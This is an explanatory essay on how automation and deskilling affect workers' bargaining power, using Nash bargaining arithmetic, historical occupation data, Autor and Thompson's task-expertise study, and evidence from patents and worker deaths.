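# Deskilling under automation and the erosion of human bargaining power

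## What deskilling and bargaining power mean

Deskilling is a change that reduces the training or judgment a job requires. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because refusing to cooperate would harm the other side. Writers on work have long argued that deskilling weakens workers' bargaining power. In their account, a machine or a new way of organising the work makes a job so easy to learn that anyone can do it, so the employer can easily replace a worker who asks for more money.

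The reasoning is plausible, but each step in it can fail. Workers in a simple job can have bargaining power if one absence would stop a whole plant, while a surgeon has little when the hospital has ten equally good applicants. The evidence that might settle the matter covers handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century, drivers and warehouse staff who get their shifts and ratings from software, and office workers who now share their tasks with generative AI. Much of the argument about this evidence is confused because people use "deskilling" for several different events.

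### Jobs, people, workforces and machines

Deskilling in the strict sense happens to a job. A butcher knows how to take a whole animal apart. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) reprints the economist John R. Commons's description of American meatpacking plants in the early twentieth century, which split the same work into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. One man pulled off the tail for 20 cents. Only the men paid 50 cents used a knife on the most delicate parts of the hide or split the backbone with an axe.

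Skill loss happens to a person, and can happen even when the job demands as much skill as ever. Airline pilots who leave most of a flight to the autopilot get little practice at flying by hand and get worse at it, though the airline still wants someone who can land the aircraft when the automation fails. A trainee who never learns a task because a machine always does it also lacks the skill.

A workforce can also become less skilled on average without any job changing. Economic historians estimate that about 20 per cent of workers in England were unskilled in 1700 and 39 per cent in 1850. Part of that rise came from mills hiring women and children who had never had a trade, so the rise alone does not prove that any craftsman's work became simpler.

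Displacement is the movement of work from people to machines. By the 1830s an American inventor had built a machine that drew pin wire off a coil, cut it, ground the point and pressed the head into shape, all of which had been done by hand. The effect of displacement on the skill needed for the remaining job depends on which tasks are automated. *Expert tasks* are those that need more specialised knowledge than the other tasks in the same occupation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that automating the expert tasks lowers an occupation's wages but expands its employment. They argue that automating the inexpert tasks leaves fewer workers, who do more demanding work for better pay. Knowing whether a machine removed skill from a job is therefore not enough to determine who gained.

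### Babbage's principle

Employers had a reason to simplify jobs well before they had machines to do them. Adam Smith attributed the gains from dividing labour to workers' greater dexterity, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the invention of better tools. In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, argued that Smith had missed the most important cause. A manufacturer who splits a job into processes, he wrote, can buy exactly the amount of skill each process needs. If one person does the whole job, that person must be skilled enough for the hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill all day.

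Babbage calculated how much a pin manufacturer saved on wages by dividing the work. Ten people, working one after another, took about 7.7 hours to make a pound of pins, and their wages came to just under 13 pence. The best-paid step was tinning, for which a man earned 6 pence an hour (72 pence for a twelve-hour day), but each pound took him only six or seven minutes. Fixing the heads took four hours, and women did it for 15 pence a day. If one man made the whole pound at the same speed, he would have to be able to do the tinning, so he would earn 6 pence an hour throughout. His wages would come to about 46 pence, three and a half times as much for the same hours of work.

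Babbage held that the same rule applies to mental work. His example was the mathematical tables that the French government commissioned from the engineer Gaspard de Prony after the Revolution. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent calculators turned them into starting numbers, and between sixty and eighty people did nothing but add and subtract. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who did. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace the whole group one day. Deskilling can make displacement easier in this way, because work that people have already reduced to addition and subtraction is much easier to hand to a machine than the whole calculation.

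### Braverman and the separation of planning from doing

Babbage's principle is about the price of labour. Braverman, an American writer who had earlier worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter, used it as the foundation for a larger claim about control. He objected to confining workers to a single step, not to dividing a process into steps. A tinsmith with a large order for funnels cuts a pattern, marks out all the pieces, cuts them all, then rolls them all. He has divided the process, but he still knows the whole trade. Braverman argued that no worker chooses to spend a lifetime on one of those steps. Employers impose that arrangement, which gives them cheaper labour, as Babbage described, and control of the process.

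That command matters because of what a wage buys. In their account of the tradition that Braverman founded, Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that an employer pays for a person's capacity to work for an agreed period, and the contract leaves open how much work will get done. If only the workers know how to do the job, they can set the pace among themselves. Braverman argued that modern management developed to close the gap between the capacity an employer pays for and the work that gets done. In his account, managers collect workers' knowledge, move the planning into an office, and send back instructions that specify each step and the time allowed for it. He called this the separation of conception from execution, and he found its clearest statement in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management".

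Braverman argued that skill becomes concentrated in a small group of planners and engineers, rather than vanishing from the economy, while most jobs move towards simple labour. Office work then splits in the same way. Qin and Cheon note that his critics accuse him of romanticising craft work and treating workers as passive. His chapters on management also rely heavily on what Taylor wrote about his own aims, which is good evidence of what Taylor intended but weaker evidence of what happened in most workshops.

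### The Nash split

Braverman's account explains why an employer might want simpler jobs. Working out how simpler jobs would affect a worker's terms requires a model of bargaining, and the usual one comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two parties who can both gain from a deal, and gives negotiation between an employer and a union as an example. What each side gets if they fail to agree is its *fallback*, which economists also call an outside option or threat point.

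Nash imagined two fully rational bargainers of equal skill, each of whom knows the other's preferences. He required that no other available deal be better for both of them, that removing options they would not have chosen anyway make no difference, and that a symmetrical situation give a symmetrical result. Because each side's satisfaction has no natural unit of measurement, the choice of unit must not affect the result either. The only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Where the parties can divide money freely, they split the gain equally. With 50 to divide, gains of 25 and 25 multiply to 625, while 20 and 30 give 600.

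Later economists let the split be unequal. The wage then follows from two lines:

surplus = output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback

wage = worker's fallback + worker's share × surplus

Suppose a job produces output worth 100 a day. The worker could earn 40 elsewhere, and the employer could make 10 without this worker, perhaps by using a stopgap. The surplus from agreeing is therefore 100 minus 40 minus 10, or 50. If the worker gets half of it, the wage is 40 plus 25, or 65. The employer keeps 35, which is also 25 more than its fallback.

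The worker's extra 25 is a *rent*, the part of pay above the least the worker would accept to stay. Rents need not reflect skill. Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, retells economist Richard Thaler's story of a secretary who left a university department after a few months for the same job at IBM, which paid secretaries much more than other local employers did.

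Automation can act on each of the four quantities in the formula.

Automation can raise the employer's fallback. If a machine could do much of the job, or a newcomer could learn it in a week, losing the current worker matters less. Suppose the employer could now make 30 without the worker. The surplus shrinks to 30 and the wage drops to 55. Deskilling would weaken a worker in this way by increasing *replaceability*, meaning how cheaply and quickly the employer can get the same work from someone or something else. The wage can drop even if the employer never installs the machine, as long as both sides know it is for sale.

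Automation can lower the worker's fallback. If the same machine spreads to other firms that might have hired the worker, the fallback may drop from 40 to 20. The surplus to divide then rises from 50 to 70, but the wage again comes to 55 because the worker bargains from a lower fallback. Skill loss can also lower the fallback, since someone out of practice has less to offer the next employer. In principle, deskilling can instead raise the fallback by replacing skills specific to one firm with the ability to run a standard machine that other firms also use.

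The worker's share is harder to define. It stands for whatever decides the split once the fallbacks are given, such as patience, organisation, law and nerve. If software lets managers deal with workers separately rather than as a group, the share might fall from one half to three tenths, and the wage would again be 55. Automation most obviously helps workers by raising output. A tool that raises output to 140, with nothing else changed, lifts the wage to 85.

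| Case | Output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Worker's share of surplus | Surplus | Wage | Wage as % of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Employer can replace the worker more easily | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Worker has worse alternatives | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Worker gets a smaller share | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
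| Worker produces more | 100 + 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 85 | 61 |
| Worker produces more and gets a smaller share | 100 + 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.3 | 90 | 67 | 48 |

Three different histories can each end with pay falling from 65 to 55 after a machine arrives, so we can't tell from the fall alone which one happened. The difference matters in practice because better unemployment benefits would improve the worker's fallback but do nothing directly about an employer who has found a substitute.

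How much each route matters depends on the worker's share, which was set at one half for convenience. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) sets it at about 0.1, because studies of individual firms find that roughly ten cents of each extra dollar of productivity reach the worker. At that share, the base-case wage is 45. Raising the employer's fallback by 20, as a better machine might, then lowers the wage by only 2, while lowering the worker's fallback by 20, as a worse job market might, lowers it by 18.

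But the same economists have evidence that the simple formula is incomplete. They compared Austrian workers whose unemployment benefits rose in four reforms between 1976 and 2001 with similar workers whose benefits did not. The formula predicts that wages should rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. The actual response was less than one cent, and their preferred estimate rules out anything above three cents. One possible reading is that employed people's fallback in bargaining is other job offers, rather than unemployment benefits. Another is that the realistic threat in a wage dispute is delay, with both sides expecting to settle eventually. Either way, it is safer to use the formula to identify possible influences on wages than to forecast wages.

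### What one worker's bargain leaves out

The base case has one worker and one employer, and the employer's fallback of 10 assumes that everyone else comes to work. If the whole workforce strikes together, the employer may have no stopgap and still owes rent and interest. Suppose its fallback becomes a loss of 20 per worker, while each worker's fallback falls from the 40 another job would pay to strike pay of 20. The surplus is now 100, and half of that plus the fallback of 20 gives a wage of 70, compared with 65 for a worker with the same skill who bargains alone.

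Economists and sociologists distinguish two sources of workers' bargaining power. *Workplace power* comes from holding a position in production where a stoppage by a few people can idle many others. *Organisational power* comes from acting together through unions, parties or professional bodies. A machine that simplifies a job might leave both intact, and might even increase workplace power if it makes more of the plant depend on a single line.

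Nash's model also leaves out private knowledge of the work. Its bargainers know everything relevant about each other, and both can see that the output is 100. In practice, workers often know better than their manager how fast a job can be done. Braverman describes men on piece rates who held back their output because employers had cut the rate after past increases. Even Taylor thought this was rational from the workers' position. Such workers have some control over output, and they can take part of their gain as an easier pace, which doesn't show up in wage statistics. They can lose that control once somebody has timed and written down what they do, even if their pay and job title stay the same.

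### Pay, labour share and power

A wage is an amount of money. The *labour share* is the part of a firm's or a country's income that goes to workers. Power is the ability to change the terms. People often use one of these as a stand-in for another, which is risky because they can move in different directions. In the last row of the table, a new tool has raised output to 140 and the worker's share of the surplus has dropped to three tenths. The wage rises from 65 to 67, but the labour share falls from 65 to 48 per cent and the worker has less bargaining power than before. If a slump instead cuts output to 80 and nothing else in the base case changes, the wage falls to 55 while the labour share rises to 69 per cent.

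Since the early 1980s, labour's share of national income in the United States has fallen and companies' market values have risen, while unemployment and inflation have been low. In *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance*, Stansbury and Summers argue that a loss of worker power fits all four trends better than a growth in corporate monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with falling unemployment and inflation. Their argument would be circular if the falling labour share were itself the measure of worker power, so power needs a separate measure, such as union membership or the rents that workers earn in large firms.

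Rising pay can also mislead because it may not last. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which automation first raises wages by increasing productivity, then lowers them as machines displace more labour. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, the model predicts full automation in finite time and a collapse in wages. Whether the real economy resembles the model is uncertain.

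That prospect matters beyond the workplace because governments also need people to cooperate, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Under *economy-wide substitution*, in which AI does most cognitive work in all sectors at once, many institutions might be able to manage without people just when displaced workers had few other jobs to move to. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people would then lose influence step by step, as institutions stopped needing their work and participation. It extends the logic of wage bargaining to relations where no one negotiates over a surplus and the stake may be a vote or a right. Which routes from automation to weaker bargaining power for workers have operated over the past two centuries, and would the same routes weaken people's influence over the institutions that govern them?

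## Whether automation removes skill from work

The argument that machines weaken workers by simplifying their jobs depends on the jobs having become simpler, as they did in many crafts. But skill can rise across an economy while particular crafts disappear. In the most detailed recent measurements, which cover American occupations since 1980, automation made some jobs less demanding and others more so. Machines also may not account for all of the simplification, since employers could, as Babbage saw, achieve a good deal of it just by dividing the work.

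### English workers, 1550–1850

De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015) estimate in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* that the unskilled share of English workers rose from about 20 to 39 per cent. They used the registers of 26 parishes, where the clergy often noted a man's occupation when he married, was buried or had a child baptised. They took the earliest recorded occupation of each of more than 30,000 men and graded it with HISCLASS, which sorts historical job titles into four skill levels by the education and training the work needed. The unskilled share had been roughly steady for the century and a half before 1700. The sample contains only men, so the mills' hiring of women and children can't account for the later rise.

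The rise in unskilled work roughly coincided with the Industrial Revolution, but it was largest in farming parishes, not industrial ones. Between the late sixteenth century and the early nineteenth, a man's chance of holding an unskilled job rose by 30 percentage points in farming parishes and by 13 or 14 in parishes of shops and handicrafts. In industrial parishes it rose by about 5, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Separate records for Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, put the unskilled share at 11 per cent around 1725 and 10 per cent around 1812. In neighbouring Cheshire it doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. De Pleijt and Weisdorf attribute the change in industry to the move from workshops to factories, and the change in farming to the concentration of land. Larger farmers and hired labourers replaced smallholders, which made the rural workforce less skilled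 without mechanisation.

Gaps in the registers could have produced a false trend. Only 13 per cent of the men in the earliest registers have a listed occupation, against 69 per cent in the latest, and the early clergy may have recorded only the more notable trades. When de Pleijt and Weisdorf kept only the records from years in which at least 95 per cent of men had a listed occupation, they still found a rise of about 22 points. HISCLASS poses a harder problem because it gives each job title one grade for all three centuries. A weaver gets the same grade in 1600 and in 1840, however much weaving had changed. The method can therefore detect men moving from skilled trades into labouring but not a trade becoming simpler, so Lancashire's steady figures are weak evidence that its textile work kept its skill.

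### American workshops and factories

*Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) starts from a model that Katz had developed with the economist Claudia Goldin. The model divides manufacturing into two stages, in which skilled workers first prepare something that less skilled workers then use to finish the product. In an artisan's shop, a craftsman makes a nearly complete article and a helper adds the finishing touches. In a factory, skilled workers install and maintain machines, and operatives use the machines to make the article. A few skilled workers can therefore support many operatives. In 1899, the US Bureau of Labor described a sewing-machine factory where three of the 57 workers were machinists who made dies and maintained the machinery.

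The relationship between machinery and skill changed in the early twentieth century. Factories with electric power and continuous processing no longer needed labourers to haul heavy materials around the plant, and they needed more people with formal schooling, even in manual jobs. Investment in machinery then tended to raise the skilled share of the workforce, so it is not a general law that machines replace skill.

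The evidence on skill in early factories is indirect. Goldin and Sokoloff found that larger American manufacturers between 1820 and 1850 employed a larger share of women and children, even within the same industry. Women and especially children had less training than men on average, so their share is a rough guide to how much of the work needed little skill. Katz and Margo found the same pattern in census samples of thousands of firms from 1850 to 1880. Plants with steam engines also employed a larger share of women and children, but only because those plants were bigger. Among plants of equal size, the share was about three percentage points lower in those with steam, which fits, since steam engines were unreliable and needed skilled workers to tend them.

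That pattern suggests that the cause was the size of the factory and the division of labour inside it, rather than the engine. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, tested the role of power more directly, using an 1899 government study of hand and machine production. They estimate that adopting inanimate power reduced the skill that work required, but explains only 7 to 15 per cent of the deskilling in the sample, less than the greater division of labour explains. This may understate the contribution of machines, because steam raised productivity more in larger plants and so gave owners a reason to build them. Even so, much of the deskilling that people blame on machines in this period came from dividing labour according to Babbage's principle.

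Census records of occupations show who gained and who lost as factories spread. The table gives Katz and Margo's estimates, which include child workers and, for 1850, enslaved people.

| Share of workers (%) | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 3.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| Artisans and other skilled manual workers | 39.4 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
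| Operatives, labourers and service workers | 57.5 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 23.9 | 16.6 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 28.8 | 13.9 |

Artisans' share of manufacturing jobs fell as factories hired more operatives, who were less skilled, and more managers, bookkeepers and salespeople, whose work a master craftsman had once done himself or not at all. Artisans kept their share of jobs in the whole economy, partly because growing cities employed more of them in construction. White-collar pay rose modestly relative to other pay between 1820 and 1880, which suggests that demand for white-collar workers was growing faster than supply.

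### The dispute over average skill

Braverman's critics use figures like these against his claim that most jobs moved towards simple labour. They argue that he described the destruction of particular crafts accurately but mistook it for the history of work in general. The table seems to support them. If farm labourers count as unskilled, along with operatives, other labourers and service workers, the low-skill share of all American workers fell from 57.5 per cent in 1850 to 51.8 per cent in 1910.

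Braverman anticipated this objection. He wrote that a higher average level of skill is no help to machine-tenders if some jobs gain skill while others lose it, because they gain nothing from the engineer's knowledge. He also distrusted the categories statisticians used, which tended to rank machine-tenders above farm labourers, even though a farm labourer might have spent years learning to handle animals, tools and crops. Anyone who left a farm to tend a machine in a factory therefore appeared to have gained skill.

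His complaint about farm labourers matters because the fall in the low-skill share comes entirely from their decline. If they were skilled, the low-skill share of the economy rose from 29 to 38 per cent. Leaving farming out avoids this disagreement. Among all other workers, the low-skill share fell from about 61 to 55 per cent, the artisans' share fell from 25 to 17 per cent, and the white-collar share rose from 15 to 28 per cent. A defender of Braverman would have to count clerks and sales staff as unskilled too to find a general decline in skill in those numbers, since they supplied most of the white-collar growth. That is hard to accept for this period, when clerks on average earned more than artisans. The critics have the better case about the average, but it doesn't show that artisans lost nothing or that the same people got the new office jobs.

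Longer schooling is weaker evidence for the critics, because people can learn things their jobs don't require. Education can also be underestimated. Historians have often measured it in England in this period by whether brides and grooms could sign the marriage register, and found little progress. Henderson (2024), in *The expansion of basic education during ‘deskilling’ technological change*, argues that signatures underestimate what people in industrial districts had learned, partly because many children never learned to write.

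These counts don't show whether automation simplified a job, which requires comparing the tasks in it before and after. The number of clerks grew, but books of ready-made calculations also let less educated people do accounts that had once required a highly trained clerk. The new operatives could do less of the whole process than an artisan and learned their part faster than an apprentice learned a trade, but Katz and Margo point out that running the machines well still took skill.

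### Expert and inexpert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) made that comparison for the United States. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must do every task that a machine doesn't. People with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, plus harder tasks. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

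Suppose a job has three tasks, with difficulties of 20, 50 and 80 on a scale of 100, and expertise is spread evenly across the population. Only a fifth of people can do the hardest task and so qualify for the job. If a machine takes over the hardest task, half the population qualifies, so more people enter and the wage falls. If the machine takes over the easiest task, the entry requirement stays at 80. Workers can spend more time on the harder tasks, so they produce and earn more. Employment then falls relative to the occupations that have become easier to enter.

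The mathematical version assumes that automation proceeds from the easiest specialised tasks to the hardest. Machines first take over the easier parts of an occupation, and the wage rises. When they take over its hardest task, only tasks that anyone can do are left, so the wage drops at once to what unspecialised work pays, and employment jumps. In this model, the same machines can cause a long rise in pay and then a sudden fall. Whether a real occupation follows that path depends on the order in which its tasks become automatable, which need not run from easy to hard.

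### Measuring expertise from words

Testing the model requires a score for the expertise each task needs. Autor and Thompson base theirs on the words in official job descriptions. Specialists invent short names, such as "elasticity" in economics, for ideas they discuss often and would have to explain at length to outsiders. Outsiders rarely meet these words, so a task that is hard to describe without them probably needs specialised knowledge.

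The scores come from a guide to how often some 140,000 English words appear in school and college reading. Its index combines a word's frequency with its spread across subjects, so a rare word found in many fields, such as "pernicious", counts as less specialised than one confined to a single field. The scale is logarithmic, so "luminance", which is roughly a thousand times less common than "color", scores about 30 points lower. Autor and Thompson reverse the scale so that rarer words score higher, average the words in each task, and then average the tasks in each occupation. They also correct for words like "mop", which are rare in print but familiar to ten-year-olds.

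The expertise scores predict pay well across 303 occupations that cover American civilian employment. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018 (strictly, these are log points). The link is weaker but still clear after allowing for workers' education. The method is crude for some jobs, however. Executives get low scores because descriptions of their work are full of common words like "plan" and "improve".

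Autor and Thompson next identified which tasks had gone. The government described jobs in a handbook in 1977 and in a different database in 2018, and the two rarely use the same wording for the same task. Autor and Thompson therefore used a language model to turn each task description into a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions, where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as retained if a 2018 task lay close enough to it, and as removed if none did. They counted a 2018 task as new if no 1977 task lay close enough. They set the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

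File clerks show both the use and the limits of this method. Their tasks in 1977 included entering data on punched cards, which by 2018 had disappeared from the list, while entering data into computers had been added. The method counts this as one task lost and another gained, though it could reasonably be described as the same task on a new machine.

Once the tasks are sorted, the change in expertise from removal equals the average score of the tasks retained from 1977 minus the average score of all the tasks from 1977. An occupation that loses a third of its tasks can therefore move in either direction. If its three tasks score 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1. Losing the hardest task lowers the average to 0.5, and losing the easiest raises it to 1.5.

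### What happened to pay and employment

In occupations that lost expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose relative to other occupations, while the reverse happened in those that lost inexpert tasks. When new tasks are counted as well as lost ones, a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages, though few occupations changed that much. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5 per cent lower employment. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

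The skill content of individual American occupations changed a great deal over four decades of computerisation, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Average expertise across all occupations therefore rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade.

Those correlations cover tasks that vanished for any reason. To get closer to the effect of automation, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and were the first that computers took over. By their count, half of all tasks were routine in 1977 and under a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. Relative wages fell in occupations where this calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose by similar amounts where it predicted a gain.

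This helps explain the old puzzle of why wages did not consistently fall in occupations heavy in routine work, even though those occupations shrank as computers spread. Routine work was the expert part of some of those jobs and the tedious part of others. The test is observational, however, so occupations whose most expert tasks were routine in 1977 may have differed in other ways that also affected later pay, such as exposure to imports or union strength.

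### Two kinds of clerk

Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers took over much of the bookkeepers' recording of transactions and reconciling of bank statements. The remaining work was largely solving problems and making decisions, which needed more knowledge than the automated tasks. For stock clerks, computers took over checking goods against specifications, compiling inventories and calculating prices. This left them with more of the counting, weighing and shelving.

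| US occupation | Workers in 1980 (millions) | Workers in 2018 (millions) | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 | 1.11 | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 | 1.48 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, stock clerks earned more than bookkeepers. By 2018 they earned almost six dollars an hour less, but their number had nearly tripled. Bookkeepers' pay had risen by 39 per cent, while the number of bookkeeping jobs had fallen by almost a third.

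Automation helped some workers and hurt others in both occupations. An experienced stock clerk whose knowledge of the inventory used to be scarce now competes with people who could not have done the old job. For one of those newcomers, $12.43 an hour may be the best offer available. Bookkeepers with the right training benefited from the same technology, but people who could have handled the old routine entries but not the new problem-solving lost a way into office work. Removing expertise from a job lowers the pay incumbents can expect and opens the job to others, so a policy that protects incumbents can keep newcomers out.

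The figures don't show how incumbents' own pay changed. An occupation's average pay can fall because the people already in it earn less or because lower-paid people join them. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two and found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. The stock clerks' fall of $1.87 therefore doesn't measure what any particular clerk lost.

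It also isn't direct evidence about bargaining power, because the model contains no bargaining. Firms compete, make no excess profit and pay the market wage, so a stock clerk's pay falls when more people can do the work, even if no employer threatens to replace anyone. If clerks in 1980 also earned rents, deskilling might have reduced those too, but this evidence can't distinguish lost rents from a lower market price for the skill.

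### What the model assumes

Ranking everyone on a single scale of expertise is a simplification, since a good electrician and a good accountant can't do each other's jobs. More important for employment, the model assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep its workers employed. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this might not hold for bookkeepers. The number of bookkeepers may have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping, rather than because few people were qualified to do the remaining work. In that case, automation would have displaced some bookkeepers and the higher pay would have gone to those who kept their jobs.

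The whole model depends on the assumption that people still do the remaining tasks and that the same worker does all of them. If an employer could split up a job's tasks and send the easy half elsewhere, the entry requirement would no longer protect or exclude anyone in the way the model describes. If machines did all the tasks, there would be none left to grade. Typists, mail carriers and bank tellers came close to that limit on paper. All their 1977 tasks were routine, so Autor and Thompson had to leave these occupations out of the routine-task test.

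Telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators lost so many jobs to automation and trade that they hardly fit a model in which some human work always remains. For a telephone operator in 1980, whether any work would remain mattered more than how expert it would be. The broad link between rising expertise and falling employment holds with or without these four occupations. In the test based on routine tasks, the link to employment appears only when they are left out, though the link to wages holds either way.

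## How easily workers can be replaced

A machine can lower a worker's pay before anyone installs it, because it improves the employer's fallback. In the base case, output is 100 and the worker's fallback is 40. If the machine raises the employer's fallback from 10 to 40, the surplus shrinks from 50 to 20. The same worker doing the same job is then paid 50 instead of 65, and the employer keeps 50 instead of 35.

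If the employer's fallback rises to 60, no surplus is left. The worker loses the rent and gets 40, which another job would also pay. Above 60, no wage suits both sides, and the employer uses the machine instead. A machine that is not quite worth installing can therefore cost a worker almost as much as one that replaces them. A count of jobs lost to machines would not include this loss.

Skilled workers can also be replaced by less skilled people who use a machine to do the job competently. Satellite navigation, for instance, lets people drive a taxi in a city whose streets they have never memorised.

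Economists can't directly observe how well an employer would manage without a particular worker, so they have looked for events that change a worker's value to a firm, or the number of colleagues left to do the work, for reasons unrelated to the workers' own performance.

### Who shares in patent profits

A patent gives a firm a temporary monopoly and, if the invention is valuable, extra profit. If replaceability affects bargaining power, workers who are hard to replace should get more of that profit than others. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, tested this by linking American patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. Among firms applying for their first patent in the same technical field and year, they compared those whose application the patent office initially allowed with those whose application it initially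 rejected. Before the decision, the two groups had similar levels and trends in profits and pay.

Most patents are worth little, so the economists predicted each one's value from what was known when the firm applied, and concentrated on the top fifth. The less valuable patents had no detectable effect on profits or pay. This suggests that the firms whose applications were allowed weren't just better run, since better-run firms should have pulled ahead even when the patent was nearly worthless.

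Kline and colleagues found that a valuable patent raised the total of wages and operating profit by about $12,400 per worker per year, and wages by about $3,700, so workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar. Studies of individual firms typically find ten cents, perhaps because they often rely on ordinary ups and downs in productivity. Kline and colleagues also found a weaker link between profits and pay when they ignored the patent decisions and used all the variation in their data.

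The average conceals large differences between workers in the same firm.

| Group of workers | Change in average yearly earnings after a valuable patent was allowed |
|---|---|
| All employees | +$3,700 |
| Employees who were there when the firm applied and stayed | +$7,800 |
| New hires | No detectable change |
| Best-paid quarter of the firm | +$8,100 |
| Other three quarters | No detectable change |
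| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | +$2,200 |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | No detectable change |

Workers who had been at the firm since the patent application and stayed got about 61 cents of each extra dollar the patent brought in, or 48 cents if inventors are excluded. Those who left after the application did not carry any gain in pay to their next employer. This is evidence against the idea that the patent raised pay merely by revealing workers' ability, since other firms would have paid for that ability too.

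Kline and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which nobody haggles. A firm can hire newcomers at the market wage, but recruiting and training each one costs extra. Losing an experienced worker therefore costs the firm more than the worker's replacement earns. The firm sets experienced workers' pay before it knows what offers they will get from elsewhere. A higher wage keeps more of them, but the firm also has to pay it to those who would have stayed anyway. The best compromise is a premium over the market wage:

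premium = η / (1 + η) × cost of replacing the worker

Here η measures how strongly the chance of keeping a worker responds to the premium. If a 1 per cent larger premium makes a worker 1 per cent more likely to stay, η is 1 and the worker gets half the replacement cost. If η is 3, the worker gets three quarters. A worker whom the firm can replace at no cost gets only the market wage, however profitable the firm is. For firms that had just won a patent, the estimates imply that replacing an additional experienced worker cost about as much as a new hire earned in a year, and that experienced workers received about 73 per cent of that cost in higher pay.

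The result for new hires is hard to reconcile with standard bargaining models, which predict that recruits will share in a firm's gains from the start. It fits the base case better. If another equally good applicant would take the job for 40, the employer's fallback in bargaining with the first applicant is 60, so the two have no surplus to split. The same person may be in a much stronger position two years later, after learning things about the firm's work that no applicant knows.

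Company officers, mostly senior managers, gained enough to account for the whole rise in average pay, and the pay of other staff did not change detectably. Officers may have gained because they are hard to replace, or because they have some say over their own pay. Kline and colleagues found that the groups whose pay rose most also became more likely to stay, as one would expect if firms were paying to keep them, but managers who had awarded themselves a raise would have had the same reason to stay. The firms were small and new to patenting, with a median of 17 employees, so the 29 cents may not apply to a large warehouse or a bank.

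### Unexpected deaths in small firms

When a worker dies, an employer that can easily find a replacement should have no reason to treat the remaining staff differently, because it can hire someone else at the going rate. If replacements are hard to find, the colleagues who know the work become more valuable, and the employer may have to pay more to keep them.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths between 1980 and 2007 in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so that the employer would have had little warning. They matched each worker who died with one who did not, of the same sex, age and level of education, who earned about the same at another firm of equal size and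 similar average pay. The colleagues of both groups had followed similar paths before the death.

In the year after a worker died, the surviving colleagues earned about 0.6 per cent more than they otherwise would have, or about €170 for someone on the average salary of €28,000. Over five years, the colleagues in a firm together gained about €4,200, or 13 per cent of the dead worker's annual pay. They also became more likely to stay with the firm. If they had simply demanded more money because the workplace now seemed sadder or more dangerous, more of them should have left.

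The gains were concentrated among people in the same broad occupation as the dead worker, who could most easily take over the tasks. They were larger where the firm had few outsiders in that occupation to choose from locally. When a manager or a specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less than they otherwise would have, presumably because their work was worth less without that person. Making one group of workers easier to replace could therefore help others who depend on them, because a vacancy would be less likely to hold up their work.

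Jäger and colleagues extended the model from the patent study to estimate how expensive replacing a worker would have to be for a firm to give these small raises after a death. Their estimates range from 65 to 278 per cent of the worker's annual salary. The lowest comes from a version that allows for some of the extra pay being for longer hours, which the records capture poorly. In surveys, firms' spending on recruitment and training usually comes to about one month's pay. The estimates from deaths are meant to also include losses that don't appear as spending, such as the loss of an experienced worker's knowledge. But they depend on the model being roughly right, and their range is so wide that they are better evidence that replacement is costly than of how much it costs.

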